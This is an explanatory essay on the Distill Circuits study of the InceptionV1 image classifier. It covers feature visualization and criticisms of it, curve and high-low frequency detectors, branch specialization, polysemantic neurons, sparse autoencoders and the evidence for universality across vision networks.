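# The Distill Circuits study of InceptionV1: what one network studied in depth can show about others

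## Why the researchers chose to study one network

The Circuits thread is a series of short articles about the inside of a single neural network, InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, published it in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and 2021. The work belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. The researchers spent thousands of hours on individual neurons and the connections between them in this one model, while most interpretability research looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behavior. They expected much of what they found to hold for other models too.

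### Neurons, weights and circuits

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the image as numbers, and each later layer takes in the results of the one before. The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each input x by a number called a weight, w, adds up the products and a constant, b, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise: max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Engineers decide in advance how the neurons are connected, but nobody specifies what a neuron in the middle layers should respond to. Training adjusts the weights, using many labeled examples, until the last layer mostly gives the right answers.

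InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it runs the same neurons on every patch of the image. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), an earlier Distill article on the same model, reports that the network evaluates each neuron hundreds of times per image. A "neuron" in the Circuits articles is therefore a pattern detector that the network applies at every position (engineers would call it a channel). The link between two neurons is usually a small grid of weights (5 by 5, for instance), with one weight for each relative position.

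*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the thread's opening essay, gives the example of a neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 that responds to cars. Neurons for windows excite it from the top of its grid, and neurons for wheels excite it from the bottom. Wheels, windows and cars are features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. These features and the weights that join them form a circuit.

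*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet, as a 22-layer network built for that year's ImageNet challenge. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest as an annual benchmark that had drawn entries from more than fifty institutions since 2010. An entrant's program had to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, after training on about 1.2 million labeled pictures. About a hundred of the categories are kinds of dog, and some are hard to tell apart, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. GoogLeNet won the classification task. It was also small. The parameter counts that Szegedy and colleagues list for each layer add up to roughly 6.8 million, and they report that the network used a twelfth as many parameters as the winning design of two years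 earlier.

### Seeing what a neuron responds to

One way to find out what a neuron detects is to run many photographs through the network and look at those that make it fire most. But things often appear together in photographs, so if a neuron fires for pictures of dogs on lawns, the pictures alone may not show whether it is responding to the dog or the grass.

The alternative is to construct an image that makes the neuron fire. Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and Olah and colleagues refined it in *Feature Visualization* (2017), using GoogLeNet as their example. Researchers hold the network's weights fixed and change the image, starting from random noise. They compute how the neuron's activity would change if each pixel changed slightly, shift all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it made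 the neuron fire, so the method separates what causes the neuron to fire from what merely appears alongside the cause. Without constraints, the method produces fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but looks like nothing recognizable. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as jittering, rotating or rescaling the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.

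*Feature Visualization* (2017) acknowledged that an optimized image shows one extreme case and can mislead. One neuron's image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. It also responded to a spoon with a similar texture and color. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. The Circuits articles call neurons like this last one polysemantic, and *Feature Visualization* had already concluded that single neurons may not always be the right units for understanding a network.

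Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious doubt in *Don't trust your eyes*. They found that ordinary networks process these synthetic images along largely different paths from natural photographs. They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show almost anything while its behavior on photographs stays practically the same. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) say that current methods still often produce unrecognizable pictures, and propose guiding the optimization with statistics from real images.

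The more the Circuits work relied on visualizations, the more this criticism damages it. In his 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared them to variable names in a program. A picture of a car is easier to remember than "4c:447", and it is some evidence of what the neuron does, though not decisive. *Zoom In* had relied on them more, treating a visualization plus a set of matching photographs as already a strong argument. The criticism matters little for the few neurons that the team tested in many other ways, but it matters more for the many that the team studied for only a few minutes.

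### From 2018 to the launch of the thread

Olah began studying single neurons after other approaches had failed. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he recalled trying to describe networks through topology, which did not scale beyond trivial systems. He then tried to compress their internal activity into fewer dimensions, which did not work well for him either. He settled on what he called an "almost stupidly simple approach", which was to find out what each neuron does and how the neurons connect.

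According to the contribution notes in *Zoom In*, Olah made the first attempts to explain neurons from their weights in 2018 and built tools to do so. Gabriel Goh extended the work and found the first recurring pattern in the weights. Cammarata then applied it to much larger circuits, and Ludwig Schubert analyzed one family of neurons in detail. The group was OpenAI's Clarity team, and Olah presented its argument on October 21, 2019, in a keynote titled "Zoom in" at a workshop of the IEEE VIS visualization conference in Vancouver. The essay came out on March 10, 2020, as the first article in the Circuits thread.

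The format was also an experiment. An account of one circuit, or of a small family of neurons, does not fit the usual scope of a machine learning paper, so Distill invited short articles, interspersed them with critical comments from experts in neighboring fields, and labeled the collection as early, exploratory research. Anyone could join a Slack channel to discuss the work and propose an article. In his 2020 conference slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah counted more than 300 members in the channel, though only about 20 were active and about 10 were researchers with circuits projects under way.

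### Three claims and a microscope

*Zoom In* bases the program on three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The simplest direction is a single neuron. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously and understand. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

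Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the physiologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the unit of structure and organization in living things, and that it exists both as a distinct entity and as a building block of organisms. Biologists still accept both ideas, but his third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues use the example to argue that a bold claim can be worth making even if it fails, as long as it is stated clearly enough to be refuted. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) has already challenged the first Circuits claim. It argues that some features, such as the orientation of a curve, vary continuously and occupy several dimensions, so describing them with single directions breaks them into fragments.

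The Circuits researchers also compared their work to early microscopy. Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, a book of drawings from the 1660s, included the first picture of a cell. It contained few measurements, but it gave biologists a new kind of object to study, and cell biology became a different kind of work from zoology. The researchers hoped for a similar shift from studying the behavior of whole networks to studying the parts inside them. They also used the example to answer colleagues who thought such work was too qualitative to count as science. It is a fair defense of close observation, but it does not show that different networks share parts as organisms do. The universality claim asserts that they do, and this is the similarity that matters most for a study of a single model.

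### The case for staying with one model

Size was the plainest consideration. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, which Distill described as "still on a scale that a group effort could attack".

A second consideration is that reverse engineering a network requires understanding its neurons before the weights between them, and understanding the neurons is the slower step. Researchers have long inspected the weights of a network's first layer, because that layer's inputs are the red, green and blue values of the image, but they rarely looked at weights in other layers. In the slides, Olah explains why with a mock program in which every variable, from "is_line" to "is_car", has the value "???". A reader can't interpret a weight of 0.3 between two unknown neurons, but can immediately make sense of the same weight between a wheel detector and a car detector.

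The method seems to work better when researchers stay with one network, though Olah does not put it this way. Each neuron they identify lets them interpret all of its connections to other known neurons, so the work becomes more valuable as it accumulates, and they lose most of it when they move to a new model. The slides come close to this point by listing, among the open problems, a way to study the differences between networks so that nobody has to "start from scratch with new models".

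Sharing a model also let other people check the work. A trained network is a file, and everyone who opens it sees exactly the same neurons. Biologists studying different animals of one species work with specimens that always vary a little. OpenAI put visualizations of InceptionV1's neurons on a public website, Microscope, where a reader who doubted a description could look up the neuron.

Broad surveys had also not settled a dispute about whether neurons track meaningful things. Many researchers took it for granted that some do. Others thought that networks rely mainly on texture and imperceptible patterns, and that their colleagues had misread the neurons that looked meaningful. The two views were hard to compare because people lacked the words to distinguish a detector of dog heads from a detector of some texture that usually occurs on dog heads. The slides use neuron 4b:409 as a test case.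 It fires for pictures of dog heads, but so might a snout detector with a wide field of view, or a detector of fur found only on heads. Its visualization shows snout, eyes and fur in their proper arrangement, which supports the view that it detects dog heads. Ruling out the alternatives for even one neuron takes several kinds of evidence, including synthetic images and the weights into and out of the neuron. Olah and colleagues thought that working through a few cases in this way, especially curve detectors, would advance the debate more than further general statements.

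### Interpretability as a natural science

The choice to study one network reflected a view about standards of evidence. Drawing on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, *Zoom In* describes interpretability as a field without a paradigm, whose members do not agree on what they are studying, how to study it, or how to judge the results. Some researchers wanted to score interpretability methods on benchmarks, and others wanted experiments with users. Both approaches measure whether a method is useful, but neither directly tests whether a given statement about a network is true.

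The essay proposes studying the network as a biologist studies an organism, and making claims about it that could turn out false. Such claims are very hard to make about a whole network, because almost any general statement about its behavior has exceptions, but they are feasible for a circuit of a dozen features. Someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. In one such test, described in the slides, the researchers removed a neuron that detects heads and necks facing right, and the network began to misclassify animals that faced right. If it had still classified them correctly, that would have been evidence against the researchers' account of the neuron's role.

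The essay acknowledges that this approach limits the scope of its findings, since researchers can predict little about the whole model's behavior from a true statement about a dozen features. Olah called the small results an "epistemic foundation" on which larger ones might rest. Daniel Filan, commenting on evhub's 2019 AI Alignment Forum post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, doubted that the larger results would ever follow, because he did not expect the manual inspection of neurons and weights to scale. The biological outlook has nevertheless lasted. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the field sometimes feels like an attempt to invent "the biology of neural networks".

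A complete account of even one network would matter more than partial accounts. Olah wrote in the slides that no human understood any non-trivial neural network, and that demonstrating such understanding just once, however much effort it took, would change the whole discussion. In a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah added that it might make society more willing to pay for such work. The motive in that call was safety, since tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for, and a readable algorithm might reveal the others. Goh had already given a standard for success in the comments under evhub's post. When a reader asked whether a toy network of 100 neurons would make a good first trial, Goh replied that the team was working on "a fairly sophisticated vision model" and that the version they understood should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy.

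This argument supports finishing the study of one network, but it does not favor any particular network. According to the 2021 document, another model would serve equally well as a milestone, and success with one model would still leave researchers far from a general method.

### Why InceptionV1, and why its first layers

The researchers chose InceptionV1 mainly because they had already studied it extensively. In their slides, they call it "the obvious target given our investment". Olah and colleagues had used it for *Feature Visualization* in 2017, and the activation atlases of 2019 mapped it again. By the time of the slides, the team had analyzed thousands of its neurons and estimated that they understood about 3,000 of them quite well.

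That is a sensible reason to continue with InceptionV1, but it doesn't show that the model is typical. By 2020 the model was six years old and predated training techniques that had since become routine. There are some signs of this in its first layer, where the edge and color detectors are messier than those in other vision models, perhaps because the training signal reached the early layers only weakly. Anyone generalizing from InceptionV1 has to allow for how it was chosen.

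The researchers began with the network's early vision, the first five layers, which run from the raw pixels up to simple shapes and the boundaries of objects. These layers hold 1,056 neurons, about a tenth of the total. Because they are close to the input, a circuit there is only a few layers deep, and a researcher can trace a neuron back to the pixels without passing through many unexplained layers. The team had also repeatedly seen the same families of neurons, such as one pattern repeated at a dozen orientations, in other vision models, which made early vision a good place to look for findings that might apply to other networks.

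## What the study found in InceptionV1 and what it missed

The early work produced a catalogue of the neurons in early vision, with each layer's neurons grouped into families. It grew out of Olah's effort to spend at least a little time on every neuron in InceptionV1. The researchers compared the grouping to Mendeleev's sorting of the elements, which was useful before anyone could explain it. They suspected that some of the families reflect real divisions in the network, and said that others are only convenient labels.

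### From edges to object boundaries

The first layer, conv2d0, consists mostly of color-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which are neurons that respond to edges at one angle. Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite weights, so each responds to edges that the other doesn't. In the next layer, conv2d1, a "complex Gabor" neuron takes positive input from both members of a pair. It therefore responds to an edge whichever side is dark, and small shifts in the edge's position have little effect on its response.

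Neurons in conv2d1 combine inputs from a single position. Each neuron in conv2d2 has a 3-by-3 grid of weights, so it can combine several short edges into a longer shape. About a quarter of the layer's neurons detect lines, and others detect corners or tiny curves. Neurons in mixed3a combine early curves to detect small circles and eyes, and lines to detect triangles. One neuron in mixed3a detects the absence of color. Almost all its large weights are negative and come from color detectors, so it activates only when those detectors are inactive.

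The last of the five layers, mixed3b, contains detectors for spirals, S-shapes, parting fur and crude heads. It also contains boundary detectors, which combine several signs that one object ends and another begins, such as a change of color or a change from fine detail to blur. They mostly respond to the change in either direction. The researchers found it helpful to think of these neurons as the "goal" of the earlier ones, since training produces a feature only if it is useful to later layers.

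Many neurons in mixed3b fit no family. Some seem to be halfway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to much else. Automatic labels did not settle what such neurons detect. Network Dissection, a method that matches neurons to labeled objects and textures, linked neuron 372 most closely to cats, while the Circuits team thought it detected whiskers pointing left.

The catalogue is uneven because the team wrote whole articles about a few neurons and spent only a few minutes on many others. In the 2020 slides, Olah estimated that the team understood about 80 percent of the neurons in early vision, or roughly 850. The team said it understood 3,000 neurons in all, so more than 2,000 of them must have been in later layers, where they made up about a quarter of the neurons. These figures reflect the researchers' own judgment of which neurons they understood. In 2021 Olah still estimated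 that about 30 percent of the network's neurons had been reverse engineered.

### How ten neurons detect curves

The team studied one family of neurons, the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, far more closely than any other. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each fires most for one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, whatever the curve's color, brightness or texture. The family was a good test case because curves are easy to draw and because curve detectors lie between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts, and detectors of ears or faces, which many researchers doubted.

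A curve detector gets most of its input from line detectors and simpler, early curve detectors in the previous layer. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each early detector to each full one. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. An early detector covers a smaller patch of the image, so a long curve excites it at successive points along its length. The full detector adds up these responses and fires if enough of them lie along the right arc. Olah and colleagues describe this as looking for a "tangent curve" at each point.

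Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so a curve that bends the other way suppresses the neuron. If the early detector is slightly rotated relative to the full one, the positive weights are often larger on the side where the two line up better. The other members of the family have the same weights, rotated to match their orientations, so explaining one neuron largely explains the rest. Olah estimates that such symmetries can make circuits in early vision up to 50 times simpler.

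The grids simplify the real network a little. The connection passes through a narrow intermediate step, and the researchers multiplied together the weights on either side of it, ignoring the cutoff at zero in between. They also left many smaller weights unexplained.

### The evidence that they detect curves

Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments, and the most detailed tests used a neuron called 3b:379. One argument was that feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers pushed the method toward varied images. Another was the neuron's response to photographs. It fires in 11 percent of cases. The photographs that excite it most show curves close to its preferred orientation, and those that inhibit it most show curves more than 45 degrees away. But many of the top photographs are of clocks, so those photographs alone don't rule out a clock detector.

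Cammarata therefore labeled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired for them. The labels were curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image and opposing curve, and they matched the neuron's activity well where it fired strongly. But most of the time the neuron is silent or barely active, so the researchers multiplied each level of activity by how often it occurs to get its contribution to the neuron's average output, or expected value. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of that average.

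The other 45 percent came from images that Cammarata had put in other groups. The team attributed this to labeling errors and noise, because visualizing what had driven the neuron revealed faint curves in many of the "unrelated" images. They may be right, but they used feature visualization to correct labels that were meant to be an independent check. Most images labeled as having curves also seemed to excite the neuron weakly or not at all, though the team thought that errors could explain much of this too. The study therefore has better evidence that strong firing indicates a curve than that a curve makes the neuron fire.

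Drawn curves avoid the labeling problem, because the researcher sets the orientation and radius. The best ones excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activity on photographs. Drawn angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. The detectors are also fragile, since changes in a drawing that a person could hardly see moved the activity by several standard deviations.

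The researchers also rotated photographs that excited one of the neurons. As the image turned, that neuron became less active and the neuron for the next orientation became more active. The remaining arguments came from the circuit. The weights into the neurons amount to a method for detecting curves, and the neurons that use their output detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals. Olah and colleagues accepted that this evidence does not rule out the neurons also responding to some rare second stimulus.

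As their last argument, they rebuilt the circuit by hand. According to Olah's slides, a short Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the artificial curve detectors with the originals on drawn curves and found that they approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test because a gap that is easy to miss in a verbal explanation would stop a program from working.

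The rebuilt neurons were less robust to color and texture, however, and variation in these is much of what makes curves hard to find in photographs. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters. Olah described it in 2021 as the largest that anyone had reverse engineered, but it contains less than 1 percent of InceptionV1's parameters.

### A week that became months

The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months on it. At that rate, nobody could finish a network of 10,000 neurons. The researchers said they had understood the basics at first glance, and that the extra months had added depth. They relied on a visualization and matching photographs for the basics of most other families, and Microscope shows both within seconds. Some of the time spent on curves also went into methods that work on other neurons.

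First impressions of a neuron can still be wrong. Neuron 4a:406, in the layer after mixed3b, looks like a detector of upward curves that also responds, puzzlingly, at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Here the second kind of evidence corrected the first, which is what we would expect from the researchers' reply.

Geirhos and colleagues found that networks process synthetic images differently from photographs, which makes the quick method harder to defend. They used visualizations of InceptionV1's final neurons, each of which stands for one category. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activity from a synthetic cat and from photographs of cats was about as different as the activity from photographs of cats and of unrelated categories. The similarity rose only in the last third.

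Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs excite a neuron most and least does not guarantee a correct prediction of its response to any other input, even about which of the two extremes the response will be closer to. Such a guarantee holds only for very simple functions. They recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

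The experiment does not directly test the curve detectors. A visualization of a final neuron depends on the whole network, whereas the curve detectors are in mixed3b, only a few layers from the image. The proof does apply to them, but it concerns what a visualization can guarantee by itself, and the evidence for curve detectors also includes tests with drawn stimuli and analysis of the weights.

### Branches that specialize

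The curve detectors are also grouped together. Most layers of InceptionV1 consist of four parallel branches, which cannot exchange information until the end of the layer. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b, including those for circles and spirals, are in the branch that uses 5-by-5 grids. That branch has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If 30 neurons were chosen at random from the layer, the probability that all of them would be in that branch is about 1 in 6 × 10²², which is consistent with the article's figure of less than 1 in 10²⁰.

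The calculation rules out only random placement, which is a weak alternative. Neurons that share inputs would tend to end up together anyway, so the 30 were not placed independently. The branch also has the largest grids in the layer, which might suit curves. Voss and colleagues answered the objection about grid size by comparing neighboring layers. In mixed3a, the 5-by-5 branch has 32 of 256 neurons and contains all nine detectors that separate black and white from color, but no curves. If grid size alone determined specialization, the two branches should have specialized in similar things.

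They attribute this to a feedback loop during training. The early part of a branch develops features that the later part can use, and the later part comes to rely on them. The first known case was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, whose designers split its first layers in two to train it on two processors. One half developed black-and-white edge detectors and the other developed color detectors. Voss and colleagues saw the same division when they retrained AlexNet.

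They also found signs of this grouping in layers without branches. In a version of InceptionV1, they analyzed which first-layer neurons connect to which neurons in the next layer. The largest source of variation in these connections was the difference between color and black and white. This suggests that the grouping would partly exist without branches, and that branches make it visible.

### Neurons with several meanings

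Neuron 4e:55, in a later layer, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its visualizations contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it does not seem to respond to a subtle property that cats and cars share. Neurons that respond to unrelated things like this are called polysemantic, and they are a serious problem for studying circuits. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which a researcher cannot examine separately.

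Olah gave an example of how neurons that respond to several unrelated things make a model harder to audit. If a "female" neuron excited a "nurse" neuron and inhibited a "doctor" neuron, an auditor would probably conclude that the model was biased, but if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excited a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, the auditor would find it hard to conclude anything.

The team found a clue to what causes polysemantic neurons in the car detector that combines windows and wheels, a neuron in mixed4c that responds only to cars. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car detector's output goes instead to several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from everything else before mixing them in again, so a failure to tell cars from dogs cannot explain these polysemantic neurons.

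Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. A layer with n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but it can have vastly more that are almost at right angles. By using these directions, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, although the features then interfere with one another somewhat. The interference does little harm if the features seldom occur together, as with cars and dogs, since few photographs show both prominently.

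Superposition also affects the coverage figures. If features are spread over many neurons, a researcher can understand a neuron's main role and still miss features that it contributes to only a little. In his slides, Olah listed as an open question whether some features had gone unseen because they were always small parts of many neurons.

### What sparse autoencoders recovered

Sparse autoencoders made it possible to look for hidden features. They approximate a layer's activity x as b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …, where each d is a feature's direction, each f is that feature's strength, and b is a constant. Training penalizes the total strength of the features, so only a few are active for any one input. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons.

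The ten curve neurons leave gaps, two of them large, in the orientations they cover. The Circuits team had noticed these gaps and thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different orientations, helped to fill them. Gorton found features that closely match the known curve neurons, and others that fill several of the gaps. The network represents the curves in those gaps through combinations of neurons, which a search of single neurons could not reveal.

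Gorton's autoencoder separated one double curve neuron, mixed3b/n/359, mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. When Gorton retrained the autoencoder with a stronger penalty, the double feature weakened and the two single ones grew, so the double feature may be an artifact of the autoencoder. Another neuron, conv2d1/n/44, which the original cataloguers could not classify, contributes to features for brightness gradients, color contrast and edges. Gorton presented these as examples and did not measure how many of the layers' neurons can be separated this way.

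Gorton first trained the autoencoders on single branches, assuming that each feature would stay within one, but a later run on all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature in the 5-by-5 branch had only about 80 percent of its positive weight there. The features most concentrated in that branch tended to be curve detectors, as Voss and colleagues would have expected. Curve detectors are the best-studied family in the network, but because they are unusually concentrated in one branch, they are a poor guide to how the other features are arranged.

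Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the search to the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, using autoencoders that allow exactly 32 active features at a time. In the 5-by-5 branch, mixed4a had features for complex geometric shapes, mixed4b had many for animals in particular positions, such as facing left, and mixed4d and mixed4e had features for particular species. The specialization is again partial, since animal-part features in mixed4d had about 40 to 60 percent of their weight in the branch. Bozoukov gives only examples from each layer, so it is unknown how common the pattern is.

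*Structuring Sparsity*, co-authored by Cammarata, questions whether there are separate curve detectors to count. Its method groups directions into blocks. One block covered curves at every orientation, whereas each neuron and each of Gorton's features covers only a narrow range. The researchers drew curves at all orientations and split the block's response into waves that repeat once, twice or more per full turn. The first three waves accounted for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variation. Enough waves can describe any response, but the concentration in the first three was far from what a random baseline gave.

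The ten curve-detector neurons still respond as the Circuits team described. But if they all read from one continuous feature, the number of curve detectors in InceptionV1 depends on how finely a method divides that feature.

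## The universality hypothesis and its first evidence

The catalogue describes one trained network. How much of it applies to other networks depends on whether features and circuits are universal, as *Zoom In* claims. Olah and colleagues define a universal feature as one that reliably forms across models and tasks. Curve detection would qualify if networks with different designs and training tasks also developed neurons or directions that respond to curves.

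A universal circuit requires more than a universal feature, because two networks could both detect curves but build their detectors from different parts. Olah and colleagues thought that shared features would make shared circuits likely. Researchers already accepted that the first layer of a vision model trained on natural images learns Gabor filters. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be unsurprising for the same ones to recur across models, and natural for them to connect in the same ways. This is an argument from plausibility, and it could hold for features but fail for circuits.

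### Convergent learning

The idea is older than the Circuits thread, and an earlier name for it is convergent learning. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet, each from a different random start. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65 to 58.84 percent. To find out whether they had also learned the same features, the researchers ran photographs through two of the networks and calculated how closely the activity of each neuron in one correlated with that of each neuron in the same layer of the other.

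Many neurons had a match in the other network with a correlation close to 1, but for others even the best match reached only about 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features but that each also learns some that the other lacks. Agreement was best in the first layer and worst in the fourth, and it often dropped sharply when each neuron needed its own match. They suggested that one network might use six neurons for faces and another five, which would leave one neuron unmatched even though both networks represent faces.

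A network may therefore have a feature even if none of its neurons closely matches the neuron that detects it in another network. Neurons that do match closely may also detect different things. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a fur texture detector and a sophisticated detector of dog bodies. Dogs are usually furry, so the two neurons would tend to fire for the same photographs and be highly correlated. Someone who believed that networks detect only textures could accept all the correlations and keep that belief. Li and colleagues also matched neurons by mutual information, which can pick up relationships that correlation misses, and got similar pairs. But mutual information has the same problem, because fur and dogs still appear together in the photographs.

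Olah and colleagues therefore described a stronger test. Researchers would first establish what several features are, then show that those same features, rather than correlated ones, form in many models. To test circuits, they would have to find matching features across several layers of each model and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

### What depends on the answer

The essay described circuits research as a kind of cell biology, which is a general science because different species have similar cells. Olah and colleagues asked readers to imagine a world in which every species had completely different organelles and proteins. In that world, biologists might study only the cells of a few especially important species.

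If universality is true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it to study one model after another. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of models that matter to society and hope that those models stop changing every year. It could also be partly true, in which case some lessons would carry over and researchers would have to learn others from scratch.

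Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could survive the failure of universality, but not the failure of either of their other two claims. An account of how InceptionV1 detects curves would remain true whatever other networks do, and researchers could still apply the same methods to any model important enough to justify the work. The value of the InceptionV1 study itself depends more on universality, because by 2020 few people needed an explanation of a 2014 classifier for its own sake. Without universality, the catalogue would still show that such work is possible, but it would be of little use as a guide to other models.

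### The evidence in 2020

The first evidence fell well short of the stronger test, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, and they showed examples from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 beside those from InceptionV1. They had also found a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3, in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch, and in models trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs labeled by scene type.

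The Places365 models matter because the hypothesis covers different tasks as well as different model designs. Recognizing ImageNet's many breeds of dog is of little use in classifying scenes, so a feature that forms in both kinds of model is less likely to be a by-product of ImageNet's categories. The researchers suspected that the hypothesis was true, but they did not know whether these low-level features were typical or exceptional.

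### High-low frequency detectors

The thread's strongest case appeared ten months later. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) described fifteen neurons in mixed3a, each of which fires when one side of its patch of the image has fine, closely spaced detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low spatial frequency).

In photographs, detail often changes this way where a sharp foreground meets a blurred background, as with the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the neurons also fire where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen, so the change need not mark the edge of an object. Biologists had already found curve detectors in animals, but the team had not expected this feature, so they are unlikely to have read it into InceptionV1 because they hoped to see it.

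To test the neurons, Schubert and colleagues drew images whose two halves differed in frequency, then varied each image's orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen neurons covered all 360 degrees.

A network could build high-low frequency detectors in at least two ways. It could combine earlier neurons that already detect a change in a particular direction, or it could combine neurons that detect fine or coarse detail in general, taking fine detail from one side and coarse detail from the other. The weights show that InceptionV1 mostly does the second. The strongest inputs to all the high-low frequency detectors come from the same two groups of neurons in conv2d2, one for fine textures and one for coarse. If a detector looks for fine detail on the left, the fine-texture group excites it from the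 left of the grid and inhibits it from the right, and the coarse-texture group does the reverse.

The researchers checked that the groups were real by factorizing the weights. For a given detector, let w(i, p) be the weight from earlier neuron i at position p in the grid. The method looks for an approximation of the form

w(i, p) ≈ hᵢ H(p) + lᵢ L(p)

Here hᵢ and lᵢ are nonnegative and measure how strongly neuron i belongs to each group. H and L map where each group excites or inhibits the detector. The calculation uses no information about what the neurons respond to, yet visualizations showed generic fine detail for one group and generic coarse detail for the other. Tests with drawn patterns confirmed that the groups respond to frequency and mostly ignore orientation. The two maps were nearly opposite, with one positive where the other was negative.

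InceptionV1's design might have produced some of this neatness. The connection between conv2d2 and mixed3a passes through a narrow intermediate step whose structure closely resembles the factorization. This gave Schubert and colleagues a second reason to look at other networks, some of which have no such step.

### The same detectors in other networks

The Distill Circuits study found individual neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 that resembled the detectors in InceptionV1, without having to combine neurons to imitate them. The preferred orientations varied slightly, but each network had a family that covered the full circle. Dividing the layer's number by the total number of layers put the detectors about 29 percent of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and about 33 percent of the way through InceptionV1 and InceptionV4. This agreement is less precise than the figures suggest,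 because AlexNet has so few layers that moving by one changes its figure by more than ten percentage points.

Schubert and colleagues also factorized the weights feeding into the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each network they found one high-frequency group and one low-frequency group, again with nearly opposite maps. Since the groups also appear in networks without the narrow step, that step probably doesn't create them.

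The article came closer to the stronger test than any other work in the thread, because it compares both a feature that the team had characterized in detail and the weights that produce it. But those weights span only one step between layers, and the test requires several. The comparison also relies on visualizations and factorized weights, and the article presents its most exact evidence, the responses to drawn patterns, only for InceptionV1.

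The published comparisons also draw on a narrow sample of two neuron families, both from early layers, and leave out the detectors of dog heads and cars in InceptionV1's later layers. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they did not report how many neurons they searched or how often a search for an arbitrary pattern would also have produced a plausible match. Chance could easily explain one lookalike among hundreds of neurons, but it is a poor explanation for a whole family that covers every orientation and has the same two groups of inputs.

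The evidence is weakest where the training data differ most. In a version of AlexNet trained on Places, Schubert and colleagues found only three "candidate" detectors, which they described as approximate. All the networks in the comparison were convolutional and learned from photographs. Camera lenses often blur backgrounds, so the detectors may recur partly because the networks learned from similar images. The researchers accepted that an artificial dataset might produce no such detectors, but they expected to find them with most practical datasets.

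Soon after *Zoom In* appeared, a reader in an online forum objected that the success of residual networks counted against its claims. Each unit in a residual network calculates a correction, F(x), and adds it to its input, x, to produce x + F(x). The reader argued that very deep residual networks seem to adjust the data continuously, rather than in a sequence of steps that a person could follow. ResNetV2-50, a residual network, has both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors as single neurons, so residual connections do not prevent recognizable features and circuits from forming. But the layer names indicate that Schubert and colleagues compared two successive layers inside one residual unit, before the unit adds its correction to the input. They did not trace a feature through the long series of additions, where any continuous adjustment would occur.

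### A prediction about brains

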